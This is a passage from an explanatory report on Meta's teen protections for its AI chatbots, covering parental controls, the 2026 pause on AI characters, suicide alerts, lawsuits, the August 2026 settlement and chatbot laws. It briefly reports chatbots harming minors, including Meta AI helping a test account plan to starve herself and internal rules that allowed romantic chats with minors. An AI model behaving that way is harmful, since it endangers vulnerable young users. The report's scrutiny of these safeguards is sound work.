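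The agreement changed how Meta describes its rules but not the rules themselves, so 15 April made no difference to teenagers using its chatbots. Meta said it had reviewed its policies against film criteria and applied them to Teen Accounts, and "that's not changing". The new wording does make it harder to hold Meta to the standard when a chatbot gives a reply unfit for a PG-13 film, because the company now claims only that the standard inspired its rules.

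### The controls for parents

On 17 October 2025, three days after the film-rating announcement, Mosseri and Wang promised three new controls for parents who use supervision:

- **A switch for all characters.** Parents could turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters entirely.
- **Blocking single characters.** Parents who didn't want to turn off every character could block the ones they disliked.
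- **Topics.** Parents would get "insights" into the subjects their teenager discussed with AI characters and with Meta AI, but could not read the conversations.

The controls did not exist yet when Meta announced them. Meta said they would start on Instagram "early next year", in English, in the same four countries as the film-rating standard. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta did not add supervision to the separate Meta AI app until October 2026.

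Meta was now promising part of what its own staff had urged a year and a half earlier, but not a way for parents to switch off its assistant, Meta AI. The company said the assistant would "remain available to offer helpful information and educational opportunities" with its default protections.

A parent worried about the assistant could use an older tool, a daily time limit that could be set as low as 15 minutes. But the limit applied to the whole app, so it also reduced the time a teenager had for messages from friends, and the teenager could still spend all 15 minutes with the assistant.

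Showing parents the topics but not the conversations is a compromise between safety and privacy. Teenagers who know their parents can read every word may stop asking about sexuality or depression, or ask on another service their parents don't know about. But a topic label doesn't show how the chatbot answered. A parent might learn that their daughter had asked about dieting but not that Meta AI had helped her plan to starve herself, as it did for one of Common Sense Media's test accounts.

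### What critics said

James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the controls "an insufficient, reactive concession" that would have been unnecessary if Meta had protected children from the start. He also objected to the several-month wait and repeated that Meta's chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18", according to an Associated Press article in Newsday.

Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, said the announcements were about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" and reassuring worried parents, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*. He was speaking after the film-rating announcement but before Meta revealed the chatbot controls. In a report published a month earlier, Fairplay and parents' groups had accused Meta of choosing "splashy headlines about new tools for parents" over safer design.

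Some evidence supports Golin's suspicion. In July 2025, as Australia prepared to ban social media for children under 16, Meta invited Australian parents with large online followings to an "Instagram Safety Camp" in Sydney. Ravi Sinha, the child safety official who in 2024 had warned colleagues about romantic characters, told them that blanket bans don't work and that Instagram's supervision tools protect children better, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026). This shows that Meta used supervision as an argument against a law, but it doesn't mean the tools are useless, and Sinha may well have believed what he said.

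A more practical objection is that the controls depend on parents to act. A parent has to know that the chatbots exist, set up supervision with the teenager and find the right switch. If the parent does none of this, the teenager keeps the default access. Nicole Coates, an Idaho mother of three, told Jacobs and Holtermann that she often feels overwhelmed by the amount of media that parents must learn about and monitor. A British government study of 100 parents found that they knew they could take away a device or disconnect the Wi-Fi, but were far less familiar with controls inside apps such as Instagram, according to MLex's *Online platforms' safety tools underused by parents, UK research says* (2025).

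### How many families use supervision

Meta has published little about how many families use its parental supervision tools, and the best figures date from the end of 2022. Unnamed people told The Washington Post, which Social Media Today quoted, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had supervision switched on by then, and that only a single-digit percentage of those teenagers' parents had changed any settings. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than one teenager in 100 on Instagram had a parent who had adjusted any settings.

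According to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (May 2026), the number of American teenagers under supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year. Meta gave no starting figure, so it is unclear how many teenagers the controls can reach. The share under supervision could have risen from 2% to 4%, for example, or from 20% to 40%.

In August 2026 Mosseri testified in a California trial in which 29 states accused Meta of designing its products to hook children. eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026) reports that he could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the percentage of teen accounts with parental controls turned on. Internal documents shown to the jury put adoption of two other optional tools at 1.8% for Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences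 notifications at night. Mosseri said that use of the tool he was questioned about had since improved significantly. Both tools are for teenagers, so the figures don't measure how many parents use controls, but they show how few people may use a safety feature they have to turn on themselves.

Even families that use controls may get less from them than they hope. Project MYST, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found that parental and household factors had "little association" with how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use, according to The American Bazaar. This finding is only a correlation, and parents may impose more rules on children who already have a problem, which would hide any benefit. The survey also concerned social media in general. A switch that removes AI characters doesn't depend on a teenager's self-control, so it could work where reminders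 and household rules fail.

### The case for the controls

Larry Magid, who runs the internet safety group ConnectSafely, gave a more favourable account in *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* (2025). He warned against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is. He argued that most young people have positive experiences with chatbots, and that parents should base their decisions on their own child rather than on news stories about rare tragedies. In Meta's guide for families, the psychologist Rachel Rodgers made a similar case for the new content settings, arguing that teenagers mature at different speeds and families have different values.

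Both disclosed ties to Meta. ConnectSafely has received money from the company, and Meta paid Rodgers for the article. Their argument is still reasonable. A 17-year-old who practises Spanish with a character is in a different position from a lonely 13-year-old who talks to one all night, and a parent is better placed than Meta to know which case is closer to their own child's. The argument is weaker for Meta AI, because parents had no choice about it.

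Meta responded to the complaint about parents' workload by saying that the controls add to protections every Teen Account gets automatically. Mosseri and Wang acknowledged that parents "have a lot on their plates". Replying to Fairplay's report in September, Meta had said that teenagers with the automatic protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night, according to TribLive. Those results are for Instagram as a whole, not the chatbots.

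In October 2025 Meta chose to leave AI characters on for teenagers unless a parent objected. It could have combined the two approaches by keeping the characters off for every teenager until a parent turned them on, which would have given the stricter version to families that never opened the settings. Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, conceded at the California trial that Meta "knew adoption rates would be lower" for Take a Break and Quiet Mode if they were not on by default. George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified that turning such features on by default would have noticeably reduced the time and attention users gave the app.

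## The 2026 pause on AI characters, the new parental tools and the courts

On 23 January 2026, in a note added to their October post, Mosseri and Wang announced that Meta was "temporarily pausing" teenagers' access to all its AI characters worldwide, starting in the following weeks, until a new version was ready. The pause went further than the three parental controls promised in the original post, none of which Meta had yet released.

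The pause applied to everyone who had given Meta a teenager's birth date, and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers, based on its age prediction software. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, and adults kept access to the characters.

Meta said it paused teenagers' access because it was building a better version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that one. This is plausible, since building the controls twice would have been wasteful, but it doesn't explain why only teenagers had to wait. The timing suggests another motive. New Mexico's case was about to go to trial, and three days later the internal messages about romance chatbots for under-18s became public. As the defendant, Meta presumably knew what the state had obtained. This evidence is circumstantial, and Meta may have had both reasons.

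Unlike the switch promised in October, the pause didn't depend on parents. It removed the characters for every teenager Meta could identify.

The characters appear to have stayed off for the rest of the year. Meta writes in its help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* that teenagers "can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters". The page includes the film-rating disclaimer, so it dates from April 2026 or later. Parents have probably never received the controls for turning off all characters or blocking individual ones, because Meta had tied both to the new version.

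### Topic insights

The list of topics was the first of the October controls to arrive. From 23 April 2026, parents supervising a teenager on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram could see which subjects the teenager had raised with Meta AI in the past seven days. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* announced the feature for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with other countries to follow within weeks.

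Meta sorts teenagers' questions into 16 broad topics, such as School, Travel and Relationships, and shows a parent no more than ten at a time. The parent cannot see the messages or replies, and the teenager can see the same list. A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer, which is sensible because a refused question may be the one a parent most needs to know about.

Parents learn very little from the labels, however. When a teenager asks about any part of a topic, the parent sees that topic with all its possible sub-topics. For Health and Well-being, the help page lists physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. A parent would therefore see the same entry whether their son asked how to treat a sprained ankle or asked about a drug habit. "Romantic writing" comes under Writing, together with academic and professional writing.

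Some conversations may not appear. Each app's list covers only what the teenager asked in that app, and the April launch did not include WhatsApp, where people can also use Meta AI. Messages that are very short or lack context, such as "hey, whatsup?", produce no topic. A role-play of one-line replies might produce few topics for the same reason, though Meta does not explain how its software handles long exchanges.

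Meta presents the list as a way to start a conversation rather than to check up on a child. It worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on questions for parents to ask, including whether their teenager had ever turned to AI because it felt easier than asking a real person. The accompanying advice suggests that parents and teenagers look at the topics together. A vague topic label may be enough to start that conversation.

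Meta also announced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council to give it feedback on AI products for teenagers. The council includes members of Meta's existing advisory groups and new specialists in responsible AI. Meta did not say that the council could block a product.

### Alerts about suicide and self-harm

On 16 July Meta began alerting parents when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that their teenager may be considering suicide or self-harm, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). The alerts started with parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

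A dedicated AI system looks for high-risk conversations, and a person reviews each one it flags before Meta sends parents any alert. Meta consulted parents and mental health experts on which conversations should lead to an alert. If a teenager's intent is unclear, the company said it would "err on the side of caution", which presumably means sending the alert. Parents also receive expert advice on how to raise the subject.

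The alerts come closest of Meta's tools to what Adam Raine needed when he told ChatGPT that he wanted his family to find out. But they reach only families that have set up supervision, and a teenager on bad terms with a parent may be the least likely to agree to it. An alert could also make things worse if the parent reacts angrily or is the cause of the distress.

The human reviewers should catch many false alarms, but they can't catch a conversation that the software failed to flag, which is the more dangerous mistake. ABC News reported no figures for either kind of error or for how long a review takes.

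Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggested an imminent risk of suicide. It already makes such referrals for activity on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 worldwide in 2025. The new system could help teenagers whose parents don't use supervision.

The alerts, as announced, do not cover eating disorders, the subject of some of the most harmful conversations in Common Sense Media's tests. However, the help page lists eating disorders, suicide and romantic or sexual conversations among the subjects on which Meta AI "will not engage" with teenagers. This is stricter than the October wording, which ruled out only "age-inappropriate" discussions of suicide and eating disorders. It also rules out even mild romantic talk with Meta AI, which the film-rating standard had left unclear. Like the August retraining, though, the rule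 does not guarantee how the model will behave.

### Supervision in the Meta AI app

For more than five months after topic insights began, teenagers could avoid them by using the separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson reported that Meta began extending supervision to that app on 5 October 2026, letting parents see the same seven-day list there. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the tools as global.

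Parents can also switch a teenager's Meta AI app to Limited Content, a stricter setting. Meta had promised the setting's AI limits a year earlier and had announced in July that it would apply to the company's AI products. The setting "further limits the kinds of conversations" a teenager can have, but Meta's description doesn't list the excluded subjects. None of the new tools lets parents turn Meta AI off.

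It is hard to know whether the assistant itself has become safer. Common Sense Media's November 2025 findings predate the pause and all of these tools, and Meta launched topic insights without publishing any test of how accurately they label conversations. The alerts are also awkward for outsiders to test, because researchers would have to stage a suicidal conversation on a supervised teen account, and a reviewer would then have to treat it as real.

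### The New Mexico case

Meta introduced the pause and the parental tools voluntarily, so it can also withdraw them. New Mexico asked a court to impose restrictions that Meta could not withdraw on its own. A jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the first phase of the state's case. For the second phase, the attorney general proposed a $3.7 billion plan in May 2026 that would have barred chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors, according to The Guardian's *New Mexico Proposes $3.7bn Fine for Meta and Sweeping Changes* (2026). The state also wanted age verification for all users and an end to encrypted messages for minors.

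The judge later ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, about 15% of what New Mexico had proposed. It is unclear whether the judge also granted the chatbot prohibition. If so, the order would directly cover conduct that the Content Risk Standards had allowed, but only in New Mexico, which has about two million people.

The New Mexico Department of Justice has since recommended that the state legislature require age verification by law, "not just a court order". The distinction matters for chatbots too, because an order against Meta doesn't apply to Character.AI or OpenAI.

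### The settlement of August 2026

On 26 August 2026, eight days after the California trial began, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas, which had been investigating Meta AI Studio since August 2025, announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported. New Mexico did not join the multistate settlement, which its attorney general considered weaker than his own state's, according to Fortune (2026).

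The same day, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the deal as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as an order. Meta denied liability. It will pay the states between about $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The higher figure depends largely on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits. When Meta (2026) announced the agreement, it asked TikTok and YouTube to do so.

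The settlement's main terms deal with social media use. By default, Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block them from midnight to 6am. Only a parent can relax these limits. An independent auditor will monitor compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

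Most of the settlement's terms probably don't apply to chatbots, because its definition of covered platforms leaves out direct messaging and Meta's other existing products. On Instagram, people talk to chatbots in the message list, and the Meta AI app is a separate product. When a 15-year-old's Instagram locks at midnight, the teenager can still message friends, and may be able to keep talking to Meta AI if Meta treats that chat as messaging. The states could object, because Meta must stop teenagers from using messages to get back to blocked features. The outcome would depend on whether a court saw Meta AI as one of those features.

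The settlement's terms also include the 13+ standard. Meta could previously have dropped the standard at any time, but the states can now ask a court to enforce it for posts on Facebook and Instagram. Whether they could enforce it against a chatbot reply is much less certain, because the definition of covered platforms may exclude the conversation where the reply appeared.

The term banning false, misleading or deceptive statements about safety features may be more promising for the states. If Meta told parents that its assistant would never discuss a subject with teenagers, and testers showed that it regularly did, the states could argue that the promise was deceptive. They would still have to show that the ban covers statements about chatbots.

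The settlement's stricter second phase would cut the daily limit to one hour per app once Snap, TikTok, YouTube and any qualifying newcomer had accepted equivalent rules. The settlement mentions AI chatbots in one clause, which bars products that are mainly chatbots from counting as newcomers. Meta's stricter limits would therefore not depend on a companion app accepting the rules, however popular it became with teenagers.

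The states may have kept the right to sue over chatbots. The settlement preserves claims from state investigations that the Colorado attorney general identified in a letter dated 25 August 2026. PPC Land noted that the judgment refers to this letter but does not attach it. Many of the same attorneys general had questioned Meta about its chatbots in 2025, so an exception for chatbot claims would make sense, but only the letter could confirm it.

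Before approving the settlement, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't monitor their accounts, according to the Daily Journal. But she largely supported the settlement and said she would not prolong such complex litigation "for a tweak".

### How accurate the age checks must be

The settlement sets numerical limits on how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult. Within a year, Meta must check the age of every user of the covered platforms in the settling states, using either a commercial product or its own software. An accredited third party must test each method annually. The limits for Meta's own software are looser at first and tighten after two years. The table shows the maximum number of teenagers per 1,000 that each method may classify as adults.

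| Age of user | Commercial method, after one year | Meta's own method, after one year | Meta's own method, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 16 or 17 | 100 | 140 | 100 |

These numbers are upper limits, and Meta's actual results may be better. None of them applied in 2026, because the first deadline is in late August 2027. Meta's own software is treated less strictly, but by using it the company gives up the presumption of compliance that it would get from using a certified commercial product correctly.

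The settlement does not connect these figures to chatbots, but Meta already uses age prediction to decide who can talk to AI characters, so it is reasonable to infer that the same mistakes would affect access to them. If so, as many as 70 of every 1,000 users aged 13 to 15 could reach the adult characters in 2027, and as many as 50 a year later. They might also get the adult version of Meta AI, with no topic list or alerts for their parents. The number should be lower if Meta keeps the pause for everyone who has given a teenager's birth date, whatever age the software estimates.

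The settlement makes it harder to get past the age checks by lying. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that person as a teenager, even if they claim to be an adult. It must also treat anyone who refuses a further check as a teenager, and limit repeated attempts to pass one.

These rules also affect adults, who may have to prove their age to keep ordinary access. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the new choices for families but told Fortune that the settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance". The settlement partly addresses this concern by requiring Meta to delete data it collected only for age checks once it no longer needs the data.

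### Laws on chatbots and minors

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Meta's AI characters fit that description, and Meta AI may too, since it remembers details about its users.

The law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue.

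SB 243 does not prohibit romantic conversation, however, so a chatbot that followed the Content Risk Standards might not have broken this law. Its specific duties to minors also apply only if the company knows the user's age.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go much further by banning AI companions for minors and requiring chatbot companies to verify users' ages. It had not become law by December 2026. A ban would make Meta's pause on AI characters permanent, but its effect on Meta AI would depend on whether a general assistant counted as a companion.

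Meta has campaigned for a different kind of law, one that would require app stores to verify age and obtain a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. It repeated this position when it announced the August settlement. Google's privacy policy director objected in June 2025 that such a law would give millions of developers detailed data about users' ages and would miss preinstalled apps. The law could help Meta identify teenagers who lie about their age, but it would leave Meta to decide what its chatbots may say to them.
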